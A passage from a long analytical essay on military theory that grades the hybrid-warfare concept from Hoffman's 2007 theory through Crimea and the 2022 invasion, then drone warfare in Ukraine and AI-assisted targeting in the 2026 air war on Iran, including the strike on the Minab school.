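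The capability claim itself failed in Future Combat Systems, whereas it had mostly held up in Afghanistan and Iraq. Planners had built a way of fighting around precision bombs that already existed, but the Army designed its vehicles around software that did not. The Pentomic planners had done much the same with radios. Some senior officers were aware of the gamble. In 2004 General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff, gave the program a 28 per cent chance of success, and he later raised the figure to more than 70 per cent. Neither he nor the Army ever defined success.

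## Hybrid warfare, 2005 to 2026

In November 2005, three years before he banned effects-based operations at Joint Forces Command, James Mattis helped launch the idea of "hybrid wars" with an article in *Proceedings*, the magazine that had introduced network-centric warfare. He wrote it with Frank Hoffman, who studied emerging threats for the Marine Corps. They were reacting against the revolution in military affairs. Americans had hoped that technology would let them fight on their own terms, but their enemies in Afghanistan and Iraq had not fought that way.

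The Pentagon had just sorted future threats into four kinds: traditional (other states' armies), irregular (insurgents), catastrophic (weapons of mass destruction) and disruptive (a rival with a breakthrough technology). Mattis and Hoffman expected a clever opponent to take whatever worked from several of these. They called this an "unprecedented synthesis", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

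### The same force in the same battle

*Conflict in the 21st Century* (Hoffman, 2007) developed the article into a theory. In a hybrid war, an opponent combines conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime. Hoffman knew that wars had mixed regular soldiers and guerrillas for centuries, but argued that the mixing now happened inside "the same force in the same battlespace". In the First World War, T. E. Lawrence's Arab raiders received British arms, gold and advisers but fought apart from the British army. In a hybrid war, the raiders and the army would belong to one organisation, and the unit that fired a guided missile at a tank might also plant a roadside bomb.

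Hoffman looked at the Irish insurgents of 1919 and 1920, the Afghan mujahideen of the 1980s and the Chechens who fought Russia in the 1990s. All of them mixed their methods, but he rated them as early prototypes of hybrid warfare at best, because they had not integrated the methods closely enough and made little use of the media.

Hoffman's clearest case was Hezbollah in 2006. Its anti-tank missiles damaged 18 of Israel's best tanks and caused an estimated 40 per cent of Israeli military deaths. It also had anti-ship cruise missiles and a few armed drones, and it fought in small cells that could combine for an operation or carry on alone when cut off. Johnson notes in *Minding the Middle* that Hoffman based his first definition on this example, and calls the early discussion of it "quite useful".

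Hezbollah fits Hoffman's concept of hybrid warfare less neatly than he thought. He described fighters who blended into the civilian population, but Biddle and Friedman had found them hiding mostly in the terrain, much as ordinary infantry would. Crime is one of the concept's four elements, but he says almost nothing about it in his chapter on Hezbollah. Israel may have faced a militia that had learned to fight more like an army, which is a simpler idea than a fusion of four kinds of war.

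Hoffman wrote that the rise of hybrid warfare did not mean the end of conventional war, and his later defenders rely on that sentence. But he also complained in his introduction that the American armed forces had spent a decade perfecting "an increasingly infrequent if not outmoded form of war", so he was suggesting from the start that large wars between armies were becoming less common. The Marine Corps also had a stake in the idea, since the study came out of one of its research projects and concluded that the Corps was particularly well suited to hybrid wars.

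For some years few people outside the military paid attention to the concept. In 2011 Hoffman defended it in Military Strategy Magazine, arguing mainly that it made planners notice the risks of preparing for only one kind of war. It served this modest purpose fairly well. In testimony to Congress, Hoffman (2013) tightened the definition to stress that an opponent uses different modes of warfare simultaneously and fuses them deliberately.

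### Crimea changes the meaning

In late February 2014, soldiers without insignia took over government buildings and military bases in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula on the Black Sea. Russia denied that the soldiers were its own and annexed Crimea in March, with hardly a shot fired. That spring, armed separatists backed by Russia seized towns in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, and Russia later sent regular troops to save them from defeat. Large battles followed at Ilovaisk in August 2014 and Debaltseve in early 2015.

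Hoffman's narrow concept fits the Donbas fairly well, since gangsters, mercenaries, nationalist volunteers and regular Russian units fought there on the same side in the same places. It fits Crimea poorly because there was no battle in which to combine methods. But Crimea was the successful operation, and the one that made the term "hybrid warfare" famous.

At its summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO defined hybrid threats as a wide range of overt and covert military, paramilitary and civilian measures used in a highly integrated design. This was still close to Hoffman's concept. Later NATO publications added surprise, ambiguity and deniability, none of which had been part of the idea before 2014. These additions reflect how officials in Brussels experienced the annexation of Crimea. Hoffman pointed out in July 2014 that his concept did not cover economic pressure, fake websites or the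 covert use of trade unions and charities.

The European Union adopted a framework for countering hybrid threats in 2016, and a joint European centre on the subject opened in Helsinki the following year. In 2021 a NATO centre listed 13 main types of hybrid threat, only two of which involved the use of force. *Hybrid Warfare Revisited* (2023) describes hybrid warfare as coercion "below the threshold of conventional military conflict". This definition excludes conventional battle, whereas the 2007 concept of hybrid warfare required a battle.

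Some NATO officials told two researchers that the term "hybrid warfare" helped "to wake the system up", start a review of what the alliance could do, and protect defence budgets. Those were reasonable aims after a neighbour had lost a province. The term did not need a precise meaning to serve them, and a vague one may even have worked better because 28 governments could agree to it.

### A doctrine that began as a headline

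Commentators looked for a Russian author of the new meaning and settled on General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff. In February 2013 the *Military-Industrial Courier*, an obscure Russian newspaper, had published his speech "The Value of Science in Foresight". In it, Gerasimov described a blurring of war and peace, in which non-military means often achieved more than weapons.

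Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, posted a translation of Gerasimov's article on his blog. As he recounts in Berlin Policy Journal's *The Gerasimov Doctrine*, he wanted an eye-catching title and chose "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine' and Russian Non-Linear War". He wrote in his accompanying notes that this was not a doctrine and might not even be Gerasimov's own thinking. Far more people remembered the title than the notes, and the Financial Times called Gerasimov "the general with a doctrine for Russia". The phrase "Gerasimov Doctrine" also appeared in official Western military documents.

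Monaghan's *The 'War' in Russia's 'Hybrid Warfare'* (2016) describes how heavily Western commentators relied on Gerasimov's article, which some thought "prophetic" because it had appeared a year before the seizure of Crimea. But Gerasimov was describing what he believed the West was doing. Many Russian officials saw the Arab Spring and the "colour revolutions" in former Soviet countries as covert American operations, and he was warning his own side about them. Charles Bartles, an analyst at the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office, read the article similarly in 2016. War on the Rocks' *The Moscow School of Hard Knocks* distinguishes the article, which sets out how Russia's security establishment saw the threat, from "new generation warfare", the Russian military's own term for its response.

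Western readers treated a Russian general's account of Western methods as a Russian plan. Something similar had happened with the revolution in military affairs, when Americans adopted Soviet officers' theory about American weapons as a plan.

Galeotti (2018) retracted the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" in Foreign Policy, writing that the doctrine "doesn't exist" and that he had created the term "to my immense chagrin". He argued that a doctrine in Russia is a basic statement of what wars the country expects and how it means to win them, which settles which weapons to buy and how many soldiers to recruit. Gerasimov's speech did none of this. In a journal article quoted in Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), Galeotti adds that the phrase sounds like the title of an airport thriller and suggests a disciplined state machine, whereas he saw a "kleptocratic mess of feuding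 individuals and interests". Moscow had no reason to correct the error, since it suited Russia to look formidable.

Galeotti thought the myth did practical harm. Governments that traced every disturbance in Europe to one Russian plan could blame Moscow for political anger that had domestic causes. They would also watch for more soldiers without insignia instead of repairing the weaknesses that many separate Russian actors were exploiting.

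### Libiseller's study of a fashion

In a 2023 study, Chiara Libiseller, then a lecturer at Leiden University, examined why so many scholars accepted the idea of hybrid warfare despite its weak foundations. She treated it as an academic *fashion*, a sudden, intense and temporary embrace of an idea that gives the idea a power of its own. Scholars who follow a fashion adopt a term because others are using it, even if it explains little.

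Libiseller searched a large database of academic journals and the website of a major publisher for "hybrid war" and "hybrid warfare", then closely read articles from 2014 to 2021 that featured the term in their title, abstract or keywords and used it to explain Russia's behaviour or the future of war. Academics had shown almost no interest in the concept before 2014. References then rose steeply, and the version that spread was NATO's.

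The close reading produced the more damaging findings. The approving articles assumed that Russia had used hybrid warfare successfully, and usually treated Crimea and the Donbas as one event, though the seizure of Crimea was nearly bloodless and the Donbas was a war. None showed how combining methods had produced the result. Instead they listed the methods, and the lists grew as more scholars added their own subjects. They also inferred Russia's aims from the effects of its actions, and some wrote as if hybrid warfare itself were the actor. Only just over half of the authors worked at civilian universities, so much of the debate was among people close to the armed forces.

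The close reading, which found that the articles barely examined the concept, is better evidence of a fashion than the rise in their number. Russia had just annexed part of a neighbouring country, and scholars would have written much more about its methods whatever the label. Libiseller acknowledges that the concept drew attention to disinformation on social media and attacks on computer networks, which scholars had perhaps neglected.

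Critics had been making detailed objections for years. The Jamestown Foundation's *Myth and Reality* objected in 2014 that talk of "non-linear war" hid the actual mix of conventional and special forces. Michael Kofman and Matthew Rojansky argued in 2015 that combining different means of war was nothing new, and that the label obscured what Russia was doing in Ukraine. Bettina Renz stressed in 2016 that circumstances in Crimea had been extremely favourable and were unlikely to recur. Russia already had a naval base and troops there, much of the population felt close to Russia, and the government in Kyiv had just collapsed. Libiseller found that those who promoted the concept at its height barely felt a need to reply. They began to acknowledge the criticism only around 2020, and still went on to use the term.

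### February 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine from several directions with well over 100,000 troops, after massing them on the border for months in view of commercial satellites. It bombed major cities and sent armoured columns towards the capital. Porter (2023) remarks in *Out of the Shadows* that anyone trying to design the opposite of the war analysts had predicted would have come up with something like this.

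Porter, who teaches at the University of Birmingham, collects their predictions. Galeotti wrote in 2016 that "hacks, leaks and fake news are taking the place of planes, bombs and missiles", although he was sceptical elsewhere about how new any of this was. In 2018 the British defence ministry said that war between states was likely to remain a low risk, though not implausible, and that conflict short of open war would become more common. In 2019 Sean McFate, an American writer on war, declared conventional war dead. As late as November 2021, with Russian troops gathering, an article explained that aggression short of war was attractive partly because conventional war had "fallen out of fashion".

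The reasoning is clearest in the oldest text Porter examines, from 2009, in which General David Richards, soon to be head of Britain's armed forces, asked why China or Russia would risk everything they had achieved by confronting the West conventionally. He argued that building the forces would be enormously expensive, that nuclear weapons encouraged caution, and that economic pressure, cyberattacks and proxies were cheaper. This makes sense if the rival mainly wants prosperity. It does not account for a government that wants a particular piece of territory badly enough to accept the expense and risk of conventional war, and that cannot get it by the cheaper methods.

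Porter attributes the error to this neglect of politics. The forecasters quoted Clausewitz, who held that war serves political aims and grows more violent as the stakes rise, but they expected technology and globalisation to determine the form of war. They implicitly assumed that the calm of the 1990s, when no state could rival the United States, would outlast American dominance.

The idea of hybrid warfare also obscured evidence that was already available. Ilovaisk and Debaltseve were battles with tanks and heavy artillery, in the very war that was supposed to illustrate the new method. Governments that expect a contest of narratives have little reason to keep shell factories open, and the effect was visible in ammunition stocks. By early 2023 Ukraine was firing 5,000 to 6,000 artillery shells a day and Russia 20,000 to 30,000, and NATO countries struggled to keep Ukraine supplied.

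Porter somewhat overstates his case. None of the three texts he analyses most closely uses Hoffman's concept, and Richards was speaking five years before Crimea, so the article is about a wider belief that large wars were over. "Hybrid warfare" gave that belief a name and a recent example, but did not create it. The belief also did not mislead everyone. NATO stationed four battlegroups in Poland and the Baltic states in 2017, and the American and British governments, relying on intelligence about what Russia's army was doing, warned publicly for weeks that an invasion was coming.

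Debunking the Gerasimov doctrine didn't produce a better forecast either. Galeotti was right about the doctrine, but his Berlin Policy Journal article, written before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, wrongly described the Kremlin as "fundamentally risk-averse, with no signs of further territorial ambition".

Some believers in hybrid warfare adjusted the facts. For example, McFate wrote in 2022 that Russia had failed because it fought conventionally, while Ukraine was winning with guerrilla tactics, light missiles and social media. His account omits Ukraine's artillery, air defences and mass mobilisation. A better defence of the doctrine is that one large war does not make the smaller hostile acts disappear. Porter agrees that analysts were right to study those acts, but he objects to the assumption that war would stay at that level.

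### Sabotage, cables and drones

Since 2022 the strongest argument for the broad concept has come from attacks in countries that are not at war. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted three Russian attacks on European targets in 2022, 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024. In July 2024 parcels containing incendiary devices caught fire at DHL depots in Leipzig and Birmingham, and Western officials blamed Russian military intelligence. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line used to supply Ukraine, and the Polish government blamed Russia.

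On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot several down. Russia said it had not targeted Poland. Later that month, unidentified drones closed Copenhagen's airport for several hours.

These events weaken one of Libiseller's arguments. Libiseller objected to describing Russian actions against Western countries as warfare, because Russia was using force only in Ukraine and spreading disinformation in the West. Firebombs in parcels are a use of force, though on a small scale. The label is also useful because three different authorities would normally handle a depot fire, a broken cable and a drone over an airport, and somebody has to ask whether one sponsor is behind them.

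The label "hybrid warfare" encourages people to attribute incidents to a hostile campaign too soon. On 25 December 2024 a power cable between Finland and Estonia and several data cables failed after a tanker, the Eagle S, apparently dragged its anchor across them. Finnish forces boarded the ship, and prosecutors charged three of its officers. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case because Finland had no jurisdiction. Some Western intelligence officials thought that this and other recent cable breaks were probably accidents caused by poor seamanship. If analysts count every broken cable as hybrid warfare before anyone knows the cause, the growing count looks like evidence of a campaign.

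Policy has nevertheless become more concrete. NATO has held since 2016 that a hybrid attack could lead its members to invoke Article 5, the promise of collective defence. The alliance started sea and air patrols to protect Baltic cables in January 2025, and strengthened air defence along its eastern flank after the drones entered Poland. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the members set a target of spending 5 per cent of national income on defence and security by 2035, of which up to 1.5 percentage points can go on things such as protecting infrastructure and networks. The EU created a sanctions regime for Russian sabotage and disinformation in October 2024. Most of these measures address a particular danger, such as a cut cable or a low-flying drone, and would make as much sense without the term "hybrid".

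### Grading an idea that changed its meaning

Unlike the Pentomic division and Future Combat Systems, hybrid warfare did not depend on a new device, so it could not fail a field test. Its weakness was its definition, which broadened over time. In 2007, an opponent who fought with regular forces alone would have counted against the theory. By 2021, commentators were applying the term to a bloodless annexation, the war in the Donbas, an election rumour and a cyberattack. Some later described even the 2022 invasion as unconventional. No institution could withdraw the term in the way the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems.

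Hoffman's version and the later one therefore need separate grades. Hoffman's capability claim, that militias would obtain weapons only states used to have, held in Lebanon and again when the Islamic State captured tanks and artillery in Iraq and Syria in 2014. His use claim partly held. Several forces mixed their methods much as he described, but fewer fused them within one unit, and crime funded the fighting more often than it formed part of it. His contest claim also partly held, since Hezbollah blunted a strong army's attack, but the Islamic State lost all its territory by 2019 to local ground troops with American air support. His prediction that hybrid warfare would be the most dangerous form of conflict for the West has failed so far, because the worst danger since 2007 came from a large state's regular army.

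The later version made no real capability claim. Its use claim, that hostile states would rely on sabotage, propaganda and deniable forces, has held. Its contest claim, that such methods could win without open war, held in Crimea but failed in the rest of Ukraine. Eight years of pressure, proxies and limited fighting did not bring the country under Russian control, and Russia then chose to invade. The invasion disproved the outcome claim, that rivalry between states would stay below the threshold of major war.

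## Drones and AI targeting in Ukraine and Iran, 2022 to 2026

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western planners again worried most about large armies with tanks and artillery. The Pentagon's existing concept for fighting such armies resembled network-centric warfare, except that all the services would share one network and artificial intelligence (AI) would sort the data, a task the programmers of Future Combat Systems had failed at.

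### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or JADC2, is a Pentagon concept that would let any American service's sensors supply targets to any other service's weapons across land, sea, air, space and computer networks. Each service had built its own tactical network, and many of these could not exchange data. Under JADC2, an Air Force radar might direct an Army missile, for example, with software suggesting the match. Pentagon officials promoted the idea to Congress by comparing it with Uber, the app that pairs passengers with nearby drivers.

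Soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Maggie Smith, an Army cyber officer, and Jason Atwell, a reservist at US Cyber Command, asked in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point what happens when forces that depend on a network lose their connection. As Russian troops prepared to cross the border, a cyberattack had disabled modems across Europe that relied on the KA-SAT satellite, including some that Ukraine's defence establishment used. The attackers had probably sent out a corrupted software update. Smith and Atwell concluded that several separate networks might be safer than one, because an enemy who broke into one would not gain access to the others. Ukraine's recovery supports their conclusion, since Starlink, another company's satellite service, soon took over much of the traffic.

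The goal of JADC2 is *decision advantage*, the ability to understand a situation and act on it before the opponent can. Suppose a missile crew needs 20 minutes to fire, pack up and drive away. An enemy who strikes the site an hour after spotting the launch will hit empty ground. Cutting the hour to 40 minutes would not help, but cutting it to ten would let the enemy hit the launcher before it leaves. So a small gain in speed may not help at all when a slightly larger one would help a great deal.

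Advocates expect speed to make the enemy collapse as well as to destroy more launchers. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist, taught that a side that observes, decides and acts faster than its opponent makes the opponent's decisions out of date, until confusion breaks him. Cebrowski and Garstka had hoped lockout would have a similar effect. Engineers can measure the times and distances that determine whether a faster force hits more launchers. Whether the enemy then collapses depends on how badly he needed the launchers, how soon he can replace them, and whether his units wait for orders.

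In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced an "AI-first" strategy for the American military. Officials said the department had used too little AI for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026), of the National Defense University, describe plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified and unclassified networks. They agree that AI speeds up operations, but worry that a commander who picks from a short list of options may not notice that software has already discarded the others, and that competition with rivals leaves less time to evaluate the software. The war with Iran began within two months of the announcement.

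### Sensors, drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is between two large armies that both keep adapting, a condition the trials of network-centric warfare lacked. At the front, a small drone with a camera hovers over the enemy's lines. When its operator sees a vehicle, he marks the position on a shared map, and a crew some kilometres back launches a *first-person-view* (FPV) drone. The FPV drone carries explosives and sends its pilot live video until it hits. The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex followed the same sequence, but with an aircraft's radar and a guided missile instead of two small drones.

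An FPV drone can cost as little as $500. In 2024 Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wrote that ten of them could immobilise a $10 million Russian tank, and that drones had accounted for two-thirds of the Russian tanks destroyed in the war. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimated that drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of all damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

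Watling and Reynolds also reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Even if only one drone in five gets through, a hit still costs just $2,500 or so. All these figures rely on Ukrainian sources, who have reasons to promote their drones, and none is more recent than early 2025.

Jamming explains many of the failures, and it can take effect within weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit about 70 per cent of its targets when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later. An army that takes ten years to buy a weapon cannot keep up with changes that fast. Drone makers responded to jamming by changing radio frequencies, then by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which leaves no radio link to jam.

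Ukraine has more drones than trained pilots. John Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that one person now often guides several drones towards the battle and picks their targets, while AI flies the last stretch of the attack. AI can also take over when jamming cuts the link. Arquilla, the analyst who blamed the chain of command for the network's failures in Iraq, regards this use of AI as a "quantum leap" in tactics.

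Ukrainian manufacturers are much less keen on software that chooses the target. One told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The same article cites Pentagon data, first reported in 2024, showing that Maven, the main American targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30 per cent of the time. These figures are old for this technology, and current versions are probably better. But finding a camouflaged tank is much harder than flying at one that a person has already picked out.

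### Why the result was attrition

Russia and Ukraine both have drones. Michael O'Hanlon, whose forecast in 2000 had underestimated robots, said in an August 2026 podcast that the war had "revolutionized the close fight". *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* (Laird, 2026) reports from the discussion that almost nothing moves unseen along the front of about 600 miles, and that anything larger than a soldier on foot is hard to move without losing it.

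An army normally breaks through by massing tanks and infantry at one point, then pushing more vehicles through the gap before the defender can close it. In Ukraine, massing reveals the attack, and drones hit the vehicles on the approach roads. A few soldiers on foot may creep forward and take a trench, but armour can't get through to follow them. The defender faces the same danger when he gathers troops for a counterattack. So the line moves slowly while both armies lose people and equipment. Arquilla notes that Russian troops have recently gained less ground per day than the British did on the Somme in 1916.

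Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, asked why faster computers and better target lists had not already made the Russian defences collapse. They blamed a habit of mistaking efficiency (more targets per hour) for efficacy (achieving the war's aims). A simpler explanation is that Russia could replace its losses and its government was willing to keep taking them. Ukraine destroyed a great many targets, but this makes an enemy collapse only if the targets include something it can't do without.

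Drones still helped Ukraine, a smaller country often short of artillery shells, hold off Russia for years. Western theorists had promised the stronger side a quick victory, but drones proved at least as useful to the weaker side for avoiding defeat.

### Is this a revolution?

Stephen Biddle, who had attributed the results of the 1991 Gulf War and the 2001 war in Afghanistan largely to skill and ground fighting, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war in Ukraine resembled earlier wars. Tank losses were heavy but within the range of the two world wars, he wrote, and the defender's preparation mattered most. Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022. Its attack on deep minefields and trenches in the south failed in the summer of 2023, although the technology had changed little.

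Drones have multiplied since then, but Ukraine's August 2024 attack on Russia's Kursk region still supports Biddle's argument. Drones were already widespread, yet Ukrainian troops surprised a weak garrison and took hundreds of square kilometres in days. But Ukraine lost almost all of this ground by the following spring, and the drones that cut its supply road contributed heavily to the loss.

Milley and Schmidt think AI is "rapidly changing the character of war". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, describes a new age of "precise mass", in which armies field huge numbers of accurate weapons because they are cheap. Wirtz (2025) quotes all three in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* but is more cautious. Wirtz thinks drones look like the next phase of the revolution that Soviet theorists identified in the 1970s, but that it is probably too early to judge how well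 they would work in other kinds of battle. A combined force of aircraft, artillery, armour and jammers might advance through the drones before they had much effect. Reports from the front already suggest that drones work better alongside artillery, which disrupts jammers and makes infantry take cover.

O'Hanlon makes a similar qualification. He thinks drones dominate in Ukraine because the front has hardly moved, so both sides can put tens of thousands of them where the enemy must come. Drones might also dominate in Korea, where the border is fortified, but they might not in a fast campaign in the Baltic states, where nobody could cover every road in advance.

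These positions are closer than the word "revolution" suggests. Nearly everyone accepts that fighting on a static front has changed profoundly. They disagree over whether a skilled army with control of the air could restore movement. Neither Russia nor Ukraine has that control, and no such army has tried against drones in these numbers. Until one does, O'Hanlon's narrow claim is the best supported, and it goes further than the 2000 forecast did.

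### The air war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war tested the speed idea under conditions that suited it, because the attackers had far better aircraft, years of intelligence and the first AI targeting system the American military had used on such a scale.

That system, the Maven Smart System, comes from the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, explained its role at a company conference in March. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It then identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to do so, including which munitions to use. Anthropic's language model Claude helped by scanning and summarising documents.

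American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Both men were praising tools their own forces used, but the cockpit figure may be the war's best evidence that AI sped up operations, because a pilot can do little with a half-hour-old warning about a missile launcher.

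The number of targets AI found is much less clear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats press reports that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades. Albergotti's account is more plausible for the first day, when the United States was hitting bases it had watched for years. If so, Maven mainly helped match aircraft and missiles to the list quickly.

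In a popular calculation, Arquilla takes a rate of 500 targets a day in the opening weeks and works out that each one got just under three minutes of thought. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that one person considered the targets one at a time. Many people worked at once, and they had chosen many of the targets long before the war. The calculation is more useful as a warning about the Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

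### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other counts range from 150 to 175. Four months later, the Associated Press still described it as the deadliest reported strike of the war (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*).

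The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary Pentagon investigation had found the United States responsible, and that an official had told the Washington Post the cause was probably an intelligence error. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, painted in bright colours and given playgrounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military target.

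In 2019 an American analyst recorded the changes in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

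AI's role in the strike is disputed. Arquilla blames a "man-machine failure", in which the system used old data and the humans who approved the strike did not check it against recent satellite images. O'Connor cites press reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Albergotti's sources say that people made the mistake, and that software comparing old and new images could have caught it, as could an internet search, since Iranian business listings included the school.

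The evidence so far supports Albergotti's account of where the error began, because the false label was older than Maven. It also weakens the argument that haste killed the children, since the site was fixed and staff had at least ten years to check it. But reviewers normally look over each target again in the last day or two before a strike, and they could have caught the error then. Having more than 1,000 targets in a day must make such a review harder. It is unclear whether Central Command, Cooper's headquarters, carried out a further, optional check of the underlying intelligence. Maven can't be cleared of all blame, because a system for combining information is of limited use if the most important note is in a tool that isn't connected to it.

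Barrett-Taylor and Wilde had argued nine months earlier that a precise system can still be wrong, just as a wristwatch that keeps time to a fraction of a second is useless if its owner set it three hours slow. The military had also cut the staff whose job was to question targets. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon dissolved a new programme for reducing civilian deaths as Hegseth made "lethality" the priority. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

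As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation into the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Members of Congress demanded them on 13 July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026, Reuters). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that officials meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, and adds that the administration had still not admitted to the strike.

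### Iran's answer

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. They were a strong test of the idea that striking an enemy's centre can paralyse him, and Iran was not paralysed. Its armed forces had planned to fight without central direction, and they began launching missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Arab states that hosted them. Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader.

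Iran did not need to match American speed. A Shahed-type attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs around $4 million, so a defender can shoot down every drone and still spend far more than the attacker. In Laird's account of the podcast, O'Hanlon also said that Russian help with surveillance allowed Iran to strike Gulf countries precisely. The United States had grown used to being the only side in a war that could strike with such precision.

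Iran's greatest advantage was its location on the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. It attacked ships there and caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record. Airports, refineries and tankers can't be dispersed or hidden. Tanker captains will also avoid a strait if they only suspect it has been mined, so Iran could keep most of the traffic out by hitting a few ships.

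The two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but fighting resumed on 8 July. That month Cooper told his superiors that American forces had "mostly exhausted" their list of targets, according to sources that O'Connor cites. If the speed theory were right, Iran would have collapsed well before then.

Cooper maintains that the campaign achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. American and Israeli strikes did severely damage Iran's conventional forces, which supports that claim. But President Trump had promised more, including an end to Iran's nuclear ambitions and, at times, regime change. In June, Turse (2026) concluded in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives* that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. The Intercept, which published the article, opposes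 the war, but little since then contradicts Turse's conclusion.

CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that on 4 December an Iranian official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, and that more tankers came under attack. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports and had guided more than 4,000 merchant ships through the strait. Twice in a week, American forces had destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat that was trying to lay mines. Trump argued that the blockade was working and that he did not need a deal. It may yet get him better terms, but blockades are a very old method and work slowly.

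Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A defender of the technology can reply that Trump chose the war and its aims, and that Maven did what its designers built it to do. But the promise of a fast, precise campaign makes a war look easier to start, as it did with the networks in Iraq in 2003.

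### Ogarkov's forecast, forty years on

Much of what Ogarkov predicted in 1984 has happened. Sensors, computers and accurate conventional weapons now find and destroy vehicles deep behind a front, which makes massed armour very vulnerable. But he expected this to come from expensive systems that only superpowers could build, and that was true for some years before consumer electronics made cheap versions possible. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia and destroyed long-range bombers that Russia cannot replace, though Wirtz credits daring more than the drones.

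In a 1996 article that Wirtz revisits, Colin Gray predicted that the revolution in military affairs would spread unusually fast because it relied on commercial technology. American theorists had expected opponents to copy and adapt, but few planned for copies that cost $500.

In Ukraine, long-range precision weapons have mostly favored the side holding its position, although Soviet writers had expected them to favor whoever struck first. Iran lost its leader and much of its conventional force in the first weeks of the war, but could still close a strait with weapons that a middling industrial country can build by the thousand. One side could dominate only while its opponent lacked the technology, and opponents now have it.

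### Grades for the speed idea

The technology has sped up targeting, as its proponents claimed it would. Work that took hours can now take minutes or less, using a tablet in Ukraine and Maven in Iran. JADC2's larger promise of connecting every sensor to every weapon is still some way from being met.

Armed forces have had mixed success in using drones and AI targeting. Ukrainian crews learned extremely quickly, and American staff sustained a rate of strikes that would have been impossible in earlier campaigns. But at Minab, nobody checked a target entry that had been wrong for about a decade. The US Army has also been slow to learn from Ukraine. Its acting chief, General Christopher LaNeve, converted a new drone battalion set up by his predecessor into airborne infantry, a decision O'Hanlon has criticised.

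When opponents adapted, the idea failed in Ukraine, where jamming, copying and dispersal cancelled most advantages within weeks or months. It partly held in Iran, which could not stop the strikes but found a way to fight despite them.

The prediction that the slower side would collapse has failed so far in both wars, although neither is over. The Pentagon designed JADC2 for a war with China or Russia, and American forces have not fought either country.

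## Three unified stories of how AI transforms the world, 2014 to 2025

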